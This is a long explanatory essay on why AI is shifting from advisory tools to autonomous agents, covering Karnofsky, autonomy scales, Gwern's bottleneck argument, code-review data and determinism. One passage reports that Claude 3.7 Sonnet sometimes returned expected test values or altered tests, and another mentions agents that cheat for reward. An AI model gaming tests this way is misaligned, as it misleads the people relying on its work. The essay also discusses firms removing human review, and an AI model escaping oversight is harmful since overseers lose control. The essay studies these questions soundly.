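# Why AI Is Being Built to Act on Its Own: The Drivers of the Shift from Tools to Autonomous Agents

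## From answering questions to taking actions

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Tool AI gives information or advice and leaves every action to a person. Until about 2024, most people knew AI only as a tool. They typed a question, read the answer and did the rest themselves. By December 2026, the leading companies were selling agents that work for hours and sign in to websites on a customer's behalf.

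*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) described the shift from answering questions to taking actions as a change in what developers are trying to make. Economists had mostly studied AI as a tool that firms use in production, but developers had turned toward systems that can take a very loose instruction, form a plan and enter into transactions to carry it out. The paper's example, borrowed from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. People disagree about why developers turned toward such systems and who had a say in it.

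### One bug, fixed two ways

Software repair is a good first example because a single product can either answer questions about the code or take action to fix it. OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025 with two buttons, "Ask" and "Code". A screenshot in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) shows a typical job, which is to fix a program command that fails on special characters.

If the programmer clicks "Ask", Codex works from a read-only copy of the program, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on launch day (Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*). It can explain where the fault probably lies but cannot fix it. The programmer judges whether the explanation is right, picks the file to change, writes the change, runs the tests and decides whether the bug is gone.

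If the programmer clicks "Code" instead, Codex gets its own working environment, where it edits the files and runs the tests. OpenAI trained the underlying model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. The model can keep running tests until they pass. After one to 30 minutes, Codex returns a finished change with a log of what it did. The software now decides where to make the repair, how to write it and when to stop. It also chooses the tests, unless the project's instruction file prescribes them. The programmer still decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result. OpenAI told users that it was still essential to review all agent-written code before using it. In the first version, users could watch the work in progress but could not redirect it.

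*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no accepted definition of "agent" and compared two companies' versions. OpenAI's stresses accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's stresses that the language model directs its own process. "Tool" is ambiguous too, since engineers also use it for the browser, calculator or database that an agent operates.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving or directing each step. Capability is what a model can do in tests, regardless of what its developers allow it to do in use.

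### Karnofsky's distinction

The current distinction between tool and agent owes much to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the danger of superintelligent machines. One of its objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores many routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

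Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs that differ only in the second step. Both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and the next-best alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. All the intelligence is in the first step, and a programmer who can separate the two steps can choose either version of the second.

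An earlier exchange by telephone and email, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), expresses the same idea in a few lines of code. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it against the user's goal and reports the best action. Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, asked whether it would not be trivial to add a main loop that acted on the predictions. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Tallinn also expected groups with rival systems to feel enormous pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for humans. Karnofsky agreed but thought this had little bearing on the argument.

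Karnofsky concluded that tool-like AI "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work, because practically all existing software could run that way and usually did. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence involves listing and scoring possible actions before carrying any out.

Bug fixing doesn't fit this scheme neatly. When Codex runs a test, it is acting, and the result changes what it should do next, so the data are not fixed and the two instructions alternate dozens of times. Karnofsky foresaw part of this difficulty. He suggested that a tool might have a short list of safe actions for gathering data, and that people could stop reviewing individual steps once experience showed that those steps worked as intended. This is a plausible description of how a tool becomes an agent as people gradually give it more permissions, and it suggests that the difference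 between the two is better treated as a matter of degree.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) provide such a scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and they name each level after the user's remaining role. To vary only the autonomy, they imagine an agent with the same model and software handling the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

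| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and runs the research, calling on the agent for search terms, summaries or bits of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, takes a share of the work, can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and the findings and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over |
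| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves dead ends and signs off on consequential steps |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log; the only control is an emergency off-switch |

They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very able agent can consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a narrow, simple job. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. Codex fits the scheme reasonably well. Its "Ask" button offered something like level 1 autonomy and its "Code" button something closer to level 4, although "Ask" also reduced agency by removing the means of acting.

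The argument is conceptual. It establishes that developers can lower an agent's autonomy without changing its capability, but not that they can raise autonomy just as freely. In the test that Feng and colleagues propose, an evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help, then adds a little more help each round until the agent's success rate passes a chosen threshold. The amount of help needed determines the agent's level, so a weak agent will not reach level 5 on hard tasks whatever its makers intend. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy is useful, and developers choose a level below that limit. The scale does not explain why they have kept choosing higher levels.

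### From 2011 to 2026

The products arrived quickly once they came.

- May 2011 and May 2012: Karnofsky set out the expectation that advanced AI would report its conclusions and leave people to act.
- July 2024: OpenAI showed its staff five stages on the way to artificial general intelligence. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second. The third meant systems that can spend several days acting for a user, according to the trade publication PYMNTS.
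- January 2025: OpenAI released Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser to order groceries or book a table. Anthropic had demonstrated something similar the previous October, as Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, pointed out.
- February and May 2025: Anthropic released Claude Code, its first coding agent, and OpenAI followed with Codex.
- January 2026: Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which reads, edits and creates files on an office worker's computer. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, had been saying for some time that Claude Code was already a general agent disguised as a developer tool.
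- September 2026: OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that compete with Meta's Muse, and in December it extended them to its cheaper Plus plan.

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described Operator as turning AI "from a passive tool to an active participant", but users still had to supervise it closely. It handed control back to them for passwords and payment details, asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and declined banking transactions. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) observed that the tasks in the launch demonstration were all easy to do without AI, and that supervising the agent could take up some of the time it saved.

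Less than two years later, some of those checks were gone. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can sign in to websites with stored passwords, though users still approve purchases. The larger change is that Operator waited for a task, whereas dots "find ways to help before you ask", as OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* puts it. For example, a dot might notice that a television its owner bought has dropped in price, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, start a refund request.

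The chatbots of 2022 to 2024 partly supported Karnofsky's view, since they were very capable and were tools in his sense. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion held 11 years after his essay, one commenter credited him with more or less foreseeing them. But the same commenter thought events were moving toward the view in the essayist Gwern's reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argued that agents would beat tools at thinking as well as at acting.

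### Who decides

The laboratories most directly decide what to train a model to do, which software to connect it to, how often the finished product stops to ask, and what price to charge. Developers usually pay by the token, the small unit of text that models read and write, and an agent that works for half an hour uses far more tokens than a chatbot giving one answer. Agents therefore bring in revenue but are also expensive to run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that Dots went first to the expensive Pro plan partly because they need so much computing power.

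Investors decide which laboratories can afford to continue, and OpenAI also planned to show them its five stages. Business customers have influence before the public does. The network equipment maker Cisco was a "design partner" for Codex before its release, and OpenAI worked on Operator with companies including Instacart, Uber and DoorDash. Governments fund AI, buy it and regulate it. The only public-sector partner OpenAI named for Operator was the City of Stockton, which was looking at using it for enrollment in city services. Standards bodies, which write shared technical rules, could set limits on autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency, a nonprofit or a company issue certificates after testing, stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run.

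Other people mostly have to accept the results. Individual users can choose among the products on sale, give feedback and withhold an approval. Employees may not even get to choose the product, since OpenAI turned Dots on by default for organizations with its Enterprise plan. Affected parties are people affected by an agent's actions who did not build, buy or direct it. For example, OpenAI suggests that a Dot could help the organizer of a volunteer event rearrange shifts, which would affect the volunteers. No union or consumer group appears among the partners in OpenAI's announcements of Operator and Codex. This is only weak evidence about whether OpenAI consulted such groups, because product announcements are advertisements and may leave things out.

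### The rival explanations

Three ideas from the study of technology help sort the arguments about why this shift happened. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a path that human choices barely alter. Technological momentum, a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, describes a system that is easy to shape when young but harder once money, skills and institutions depend on it. The direction of innovation refers to which of several possible technologies receive research and money, rather than the speed of progress. Much of the argument about direction concerns automation, in which a machine does a task in place of a person, and augmentation, in which it helps a person do the task better. Companies do not always separate the two. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic invited developers to delegate substantial engineering tasks and described the product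 as a step toward systems that augment human capabilities.

There are five competing explanations for the shift to agents. Agents may perform better than tools, so anyone who wants good results ends up with them. Technology may develop in a fixed order, in which agents came next. Developers and investors may have chosen agents when they could have funded something else. Laboratories may be racing, each afraid to keep a human in the loop while its rivals remove theirs. Or governments may want autonomous systems for growth and military strength, and be pushing the industry to build them. Several of these explanations could be true together, but they give different answers to four questions.

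1. Is autonomy built in? If it comes along with capability, the explanations from performance and from a fixed path gain ground. If developers have to add it through training and product design, somebody chose it.
2. Do buyers want it? Customers who pay for agents and then switch off the approvals would support the explanation from performance. Customers who keep the approvals on, while companies press them to let go, would point toward the suppliers and their investors.
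3. Who is consulted? If a small group chose this direction, it could have asked workers and affected parties first, and its failure to do so needs defending. If competition forces the pace, even a laboratory that wanted to ask might think it could not afford the delay.
4. Can the direction change? A determinist expects rules and protests to make little difference. Hughes's idea implies that they can work, at a cost that rises each year. On the racing account a laboratory that slows down alone loses its place, so rivals would have to move together, whereas if investors' choices set the course, different funding or different law could reset it.

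## The argument that agents outperform tools

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 and revised for years afterwards, makes the fullest case that performance explains the shift from tools to agents. He argues that buyers, builders and armies will keep turning tools into agents because agents are worth more money and are also better at thinking. These two claims rest on different premises and have held up differently since.

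### The person as the bottleneck

Gwern begins the economic half of the argument with the claim that people want outcomes and settle for advice when they can't get them. In his examples, drivers would rather arrive without driving than get good advice about a route, and investors would rather have the profit than an excellent stock tip.

His next premise is that a person who must approve each step takes time, and that this time does not shrink when the machine gets faster. Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering published in 1967, gives the limit. If faster machines speed up a fraction p of a job N times and leave the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

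1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

which never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large N becomes.

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes of human review. If the machine becomes 20 times faster, its work takes 3 minutes and the total falls from 70 minutes to 13. The job is only 5.4 times faster, and review now takes up 10 of the 13 minutes. Even if the machine work took no time, the job would be only seven times faster.

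The speed-up also strengthens the incentive to drop the review, even though the reviewer is no worse at reviewing. With the slow machine, dropping it cuts the job from 70 minutes to 60, which few firms would think worth much risk. With the fast machine, it cuts the job from 13 minutes to 3, so the same equipment gets through more than four times as many jobs. Gwern concludes that the gain from replacing the person grows as AI improves, and that it may eventually be worth using an AI that is inferior in many respects but cheaper or faster.

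A decade later, Gwern's *Guardian Angels* restated the point for a world where copies of a model are cheap. One programmer reviewing the work of 10 copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, will never be as valuable as 10,000 copies working without review. If each review takes 10 minutes, a person can check six jobs an hour, however many copies are running.

Amdahl's law is less decisive than it looks, because it describes a fixed job and a person who checks all of it. If a firm reviewed one job in five in the example above, review would average 2 minutes a job and the total would average 5, which captures most of the gain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, but treats the share of a task that is new enough to need human judgment as the slow part. Removing approvals doesn't remove that share, since someone still has to work out what the task requires. The paper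 also cites Gustafson's law, the standard reply to Amdahl, which is that people with more computing power tend to take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. For agents, that means more routine jobs in the same time.

### Chess, trading, drones and YouTube

Another premise of the economic half is that people contribute less to quality as the machine improves, and eventually make the results worse. Gwern's best example is advanced chess, in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and relied on the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters were doing well by choosing among moves their programs suggested. From about 2007, human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and the human role shrank mostly to preparing openings.

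Human oversight slows high-frequency trading, where competitors act in microseconds. If a human overseer takes up half the time needed for each decision, improving the trading algorithm can at most double its speed. Gwern was therefore not surprised that faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital ran up ruinous losses in 2012 before staff could stop it. He also reported that the US Air Force was struggling to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its military drones, and that operational pressure was slowly leading overseers to approve decisions without real scrutiny. He expected a slide into fully autonomous drone warfare, and saw as a sign of it that Pentagon papers by 2019 were discussing weapons that people would audit only afterwards.

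Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. A chess game has a clear result within hours and little is at stake, so players could learn by trial and error when to stop interfering. Trading programs are very fast, but many follow fairly simple rules. They show that speed can be a reason to take decisions away from people, not that a clever agent beats a clever adviser. Gwern also mentions that most airline accidents now involve human error, and doubts whether pilots make flying safer overall. But accident records leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

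YouTube is a closer comparison because the same product moved from one design to the other. Its recommendation software used to predict the next video a viewer would watch. Engineers then used reinforcement learning to make it choose videos for their effect on what the viewer did later. The lead researcher, whom Gwern quotes, called the change "The largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years" and said it could lead users toward a different state. The improvement was on YouTube's own measures, which don't show whether viewers wanted to be in a different state. The economic argument largely leaves out cases where the buyer of the system and the people it acts on want different things.

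### What happened to code review

Software companies have since run something close to a test of the bottleneck argument. Programmers propose a change as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reads before it joins the main program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

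The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the mandate, software was reviewing more changes than people were, and a growing share of the human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed and the rate of fixes after merging both stayed flat.

As Amdahl's law would predict, output rose, review became the slow part, and the company sent work around it. The flat rate of reversals only weakly supports the idea that human reviewers had been adding little, because engineers reverse a change when somebody notices a fault, and a program can become harder to understand for a long time before anything fails. The company was also an unusually favorable site, with no limit on spending for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than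 to an industry average. The bottleneck was pressing partly because management had chosen to count merged changes. A company that counted defects instead might have hired more reviewers.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes two camps of programmers, one that sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised productivity gains and another that wants people accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM is in the first camp, and its instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

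Human review may also be getting worse because overseers rely on AI. Gwern predicted that they would lose their skills, like drivers who follow GPS directions, until they introduced more errors than they fixed. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that long use of AI wears down the abilities oversight depends on, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that developers should treat the needs of overseers as equal in importance to the capability of the agent, and should design products and working practices that keep judgment sharp. If that is feasible, human reviewers perform poorly partly because of how companies build agents, and their poor performance isn't independent proof that people have nothing to add.

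### Acting in order to learn

The other half of Gwern's essay concerns work that seems to need no action at all, such as classifying pictures or answering questions. He points out that even this work involves choices, such as which examples to learn from, which parts of a question deserve more computation, when to stop and what to look up. Developers often make these choices in advance, but the results of each choice can be measured, so a system can learn to choose well by the same methods that work for games. Adaptive choices usually beat a fixed plan, so he argues that a system free to choose will end up better at giving answers too.

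Active learning, in which a system picks the examples it will learn from, shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. If it tests random temperatures, it will need on the order of 1,000 tests. If it instead tests the midpoint of the remaining range each time, every result halves that range, and 10 tests are enough because 2^10 is 1,024. In general, to reach an error of ε the learner needs roughly log(1/ε) examples instead of roughly 1/ε. This toy problem has one clean threshold and no misleading results. For more ordinary experiments, Gwern cites possible gains of 50% or more over naive designs such as splitting a sample evenly.

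Agents can also use outside software to get information as they work. A model that can search the web can read one result and choose its next query based on what it finds. A model that can run code can check whether its guess was right, as Codex does when it tests a fix. A system limited to data that someone else collected has to give its best guess without checking it or searching further.

Some skills can barely be learned without trying them. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system couldn't learn to pick anything up by studying it. Expert examples are also incomplete, because experts avoid terrible situations and so never demonstrate how to get out of one. Gwern points to Go programs that learned only from human games and struggled badly against strategies too bad for any human to use. One mistake puts such a program in an unfamiliar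 position, where it makes more mistakes, and the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, then surpassed all human players by playing against itself.

All this is good evidence that choosing and trying help a system learn. It is weaker evidence for selling autonomous agents, because Gwern uses "action" very broadly. His examples include attention, which lets a neural network give some parts of its input more weight than others. A chatbot that uses attention still leaves every outside action to its user, so it remains a tool in Karnofsky's sense. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only on a simulated board, and its owners could have used the finished program purely to suggest moves. Developers can let a system act during training and then sell it as an adviser. The essay's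 argument applies to the finished product only when the system must keep acting to think, as when it has to run an experiment to answer a question.

### An agent can always behave like a tool

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose only to communicate, in which case it is a tool. So an agent does at least as well as a tool, and does better wherever action helps.

In symbols, let T be the set of all strategies open to a tool, let A be the set open to an agent, and let V(s) be the value of the results of strategy s. Every strategy in T is also in A. Therefore

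max V(s) over A ≥ max V(s) over T

since adding options to a set cannot lower the best one. The inequality is not strict, and Gwern accepts that someone could grant the proof and still think tools and agents equally intelligent.

The mathematics is sound, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and the products people can buy are neither. It applies to a real product only if three conditions hold.

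- **The right objective.** V has to measure what people care about. If developers reward an agent for passing tests, more freedom means more ways to pass them badly. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the expected test values directly instead of solving the problem, and sometimes altered the tests. A tool might propose the same trick, but a programmer would have a chance to refuse it.
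- **Enough learning.** The agent has to find its best strategy in a much larger set. Gwern states this condition himself: the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon to repay the cost of exploring. It also needs to recognize the occasions on which a person's judgment is better than its own.
- **No extra cost of error.** Bad advice does no harm until someone follows it, whereas a bad action does its harm at once.

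A hypothetical example shows how the result can reverse. Suppose that skipping human review saves $40 a task but leaves a 1% chance of an error that costs $5,000. The expected loss is $50, so the autonomous agent is $10 a task worse than the supervised one, although it is much faster. Skipping review breaks even at an error rate of 0.8%. At 0.5%, the expected loss is $25, and skipping review saves a net $15 a task. If an error would cost $50,000, the error rate has to be below 0.08% for skipping review to save money.

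This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. A tired reviewer who catches half of them prevents only $25 of losses at a cost of $40, so the firm does better without the review even at the original 1% error rate. It also assumes that the firm pays for the mistakes. If the $5,000 loss falls on a stranger who cannot recover it, the firm saves $40 by skipping the review, and the market rewards an arrangement that makes society poorer overall. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. The example suggests that economic pressure is real but can favor either keeping the review or dropping it, depending on the error rate, the stakes and who is liable.

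### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that tools alone would not bring the same economic benefits, but he disagrees about where the intelligence comes from. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he observed that a person driving a forklift is stronger than a champion weightlifter. We could say the strength belongs to the pair. Similarly, a large language model could supply intelligence to its operator, whether a person or another AI, without having any goals of its own.

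The argument depends on how developers trained language models at the time. They spent nearly all the computation on predicting the next token in a huge, fixed body of text, then adjusted the model with a much smaller amount of further training. Barak put prediction's share of the computation at 99.9% for an imagined stock-trading agent built on GPT-4. He thought this split was unavoidable because a model can't take an action and wait for a reward at each of trillions of training steps. If intelligence grows with computation, then most of it comes from the prediction stage, in which the model never acts, and tools and agents can specialize while sharing the same underlying model.

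In an earlier essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, Barak and Edelman (2022) applied a similar idea to organizations. They imagined two competing firms, one with AI engineers and advisers under a human chief executive and the other made up entirely of AI, and thought it far from obvious that the all-AI firm would win. Engineering work gets quick feedback and rewards superior skill, they argued, but long-term strategy deals with chaotic systems that become unpredictable beyond some horizon, so even a brilliant planner may do no better than simple rules of thumb. As evidence, they noted that chief executives and political leaders do not generally come from the top 0.1% on tests of cognitive ability. One reader replied that this proves little, since selecting leaders for charisma or luck as well would lower their average score even if intelligence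 helped at every level. Another wondered how easily an AI adviser might take over decisions from the human it advises.

Gwern's essay predates Barak's objection but suggests an answer to it. He agrees that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but defends it as the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Static text is plentiful, but he argues that a learner needs the right data and gains little from more of the same. He also sees little separation between predicting and acting, because GPT-3 learned to imitate agents just by predicting what people had written. A reader of Barak's post argued that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that commercial competition gives people a reason to do so.

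Training practice has since moved toward Gwern's position. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same underlying model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months all its gains came from reinforcement learning and other later training. This suggests that the later stage is more than a light adapter.

But the shift to reinforcement learning does not make tools obsolete. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord stresses how little this newer method delivers for the computation it uses. A model learning to predict text gets a correction at every token, whereas one trained with reinforcement learning may get a single right-or-wrong signal after thousands of tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* summarizes Ord's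 estimate that developers need roughly 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more computation when the model is answering. Epoch AI replies that such estimates rest on thin data and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly.

Barak was right about the foundation, since OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned from prediction, but he underestimated how much developers would build on it. Predictive training may also partly explain why agents are usable. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one participant suggested that ChatGPT avoids absurdly literal readings of instructions because its base model learned to imitate people.

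### Armstrong's version

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagined asking a very capable tool for the best plan to reach some goal with its owner's resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, which is smart, fast and possibly able to improve itself, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that has this effect along the way, or an arrangement under which people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends. Armstrong's argument does not rely on markets or on training.

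One commenter objected that a sensible request includes a stopping point, so a tool asked to work out how to make a million paperclips and then stop would be disobeying if it created something that kept going. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the suggesting, so the tool could recommend a plan that makes it an agent and then stop as told. Others complained that he had not defined "tool" or "agent" well enough to say when one became the other. He conceded that his was a toy example and that establishing its relevance to real systems would take much longer.

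The argument also assumes that the tool ignores risk. A planner that accounted for its own possible errors, or for its owner's reluctance to hand over control, might recommend keeping the owner in charge. The companies now selling agents also didn't need a tool to recommend building them. Another commenter on Armstrong's post asked how anyone would stop people from giving a tool a bit more independence whenever the next small step looked sensible. That gradual process is closer to what happened between Operator and Dots.

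### Which predictions have held

By late 2026, the economic half of Gwern's argument looks largely right about direction. The leading companies sell agents, and in at least some software firms human review has become the slowest step, so those firms check less. His stronger expectation, that people would leave the loop altogether, has held in some cases. StrongDM forbids human review of code, while Dots still ask before buying anything. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since approving a purchase takes seconds and a wrong one is a nuisance to undo.

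The half of the argument about intelligence has held up in a narrower form. Much of the recent progress has come from learning by trial and error, and models that can search and run code can answer questions that they would have to guess at from training data alone. But a system can have both advantages and still need approval before it acts.

Gwern himself now describes agents that go in loops, make fatal errors, cheat to obtain their reward and fail to fix mistakes that users point out. He thinks this happens partly because a model's internal settings stay frozen after training, so an hour spent correcting it teaches it nothing lasting. His proof depended on agents learning enough, and these failures break that condition. He has founded a company to build his proposed remedy, a model trained to emulate one particular user. It would ask that user whenever it was unsure and keep learning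 from the answers. He thinks this could bring autonomy above 99% but perhaps not to 100%, so a person would still be there for the doubtful cases.

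## The argument that the path of technology is fixed

Gwern's argument from performance allows for a society that prefers tools and accepts weaker performance to keep them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, deny that society has this option. They call the choice between agents that take over whole jobs and tools that assist people a false one, because somebody will build the agents whatever anyone else decides. In their view, developers can only choose whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

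The three men founded Mechanize, a company that works toward automating the entire economy, and their essay ends with a recruiting pitch: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." It helps an employer in this business if recruits believe the work will happen whether or not they join. That is a good reason to check the essay's premises, though it doesn't make them false.

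### From the telephone to the cleaning robot

The essay begins with the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this structure a "tech tree" and argue that people discover it rather than design it. Their main evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same way to smelt aluminum. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone. The essay's example from AI is GPT-4. Judging by the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, the computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained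 GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues also cite isolated societies as evidence. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilization had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years, yet it too had irrigated fields, street grids, cotton cloth, currency, tax officials and a professional army. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and compare this to how vertebrates and octopuses independently evolved very similar eyes.

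The essay then argues that societies have sometimes held a technology back because restraint is easy when a substitute works about as well and costs little more. The United States could nearly give up on nuclear power because it had coal, oil and gas. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted official back doors, but its controls collapsed within five years. The essay admits that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but replies that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

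The last step of the argument puts AI agents in the same class as nuclear weapons. If an inventor builds a better vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm to help a human cleaner, each room still needs a person in it. If the inventor instead builds a robot that cleans alone, a factory can make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of nearly every job. In their view, AI assistants have a market only because AI can't yet do the work without people. They expect full substitutes to eventually be far more competitive, and any nation that refuses AI to fall far behind.

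### Dafoe's mechanism

Scholars have long objected to determinism by arguing that technology cannot want anything. Writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul described technology almost as a force with its own will, but the historians and sociologists who followed them studied particular inventions closely and found only people arguing and making decisions.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that needs no such will, in a doctoral thesis and a paper published in 2015. Dafoe, now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, restated the idea in 2025 to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger in war, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. A well-known argument against determinism is that technology merely opens a door.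 Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through".

Dafoe's best case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two centuries, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe overstates the result when he says that Japan lost the technology, since farmers and local lords kept matchlock guns throughout the period. But Japan did fall far behind in arms. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to return with more ships. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could from Western industry. Japan had made a real choice, but it could keep to it only while the sea and the indifference of stronger countries protected the country.

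This kind of selection acts on whole societies over generations, which may be why historians who study one workshop or one design rarely see it. Dafoe compares these historians to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and who laugh at a colleague for noticing that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The colleague is right about the pattern but can't explain it. People also act before competition punishes them. Aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels so that they don't discover flaws in a crash, and governments modernize for fear of wars that may never come. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad make the related argument that competition between states makes leaders more willing to pass policies that speed up the adoption of technology.

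If fear of competition can have the same effect as competition itself, however, it is hard to tell a real threat from a belief in one. Dafoe concedes that a critic could just as well blame an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. The atomic bomb is an awkward example for determinists because the Americans were racing a rival that had hardly started. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Franklin Roosevelt about uranium bombs and hinted at German interest in them. The letter helped lead to the Manhattan Project, which set out to beat Germany to the bomb. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recounts that Germany never mounted a sustained effort.

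Dafoe's theory is also much weaker than the Mechanize essay's, which makes it more believable. It predicts that societies will not refuse a decisive technology forever, but not what year they will adopt it or what the product will look like. Dafoe thinks a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few people at pivotal moments, and gives this as a reason he joined DeepMind.

### How often people invent the same thing twice

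Lists of simultaneous inventions show that coincidences happen but not how often, because nobody compiles lists of inventions that only one person thought of. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter tried to estimate the rate. He took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other people who had plausibly worked on each one independently. He found some parallel effort in 105 cases, or 55%. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or came close. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The rate of parallel effort varied little over the period or between fields such as chemistry and electronics.

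Independent discovery is far less common in ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several estimates. In a database of protein structures that covers nearly the whole field, separate teams had worked on the same protein at the same time in 2.9% of cases. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first suggest a rate of about 0.02% for patents.

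These rates can be turned into a rough guess about what would happen if the original inventor had never lived. If the chance that someone else makes the discovery in any given year is p, the chance that nobody has made it after t years is

(1 − p)^t

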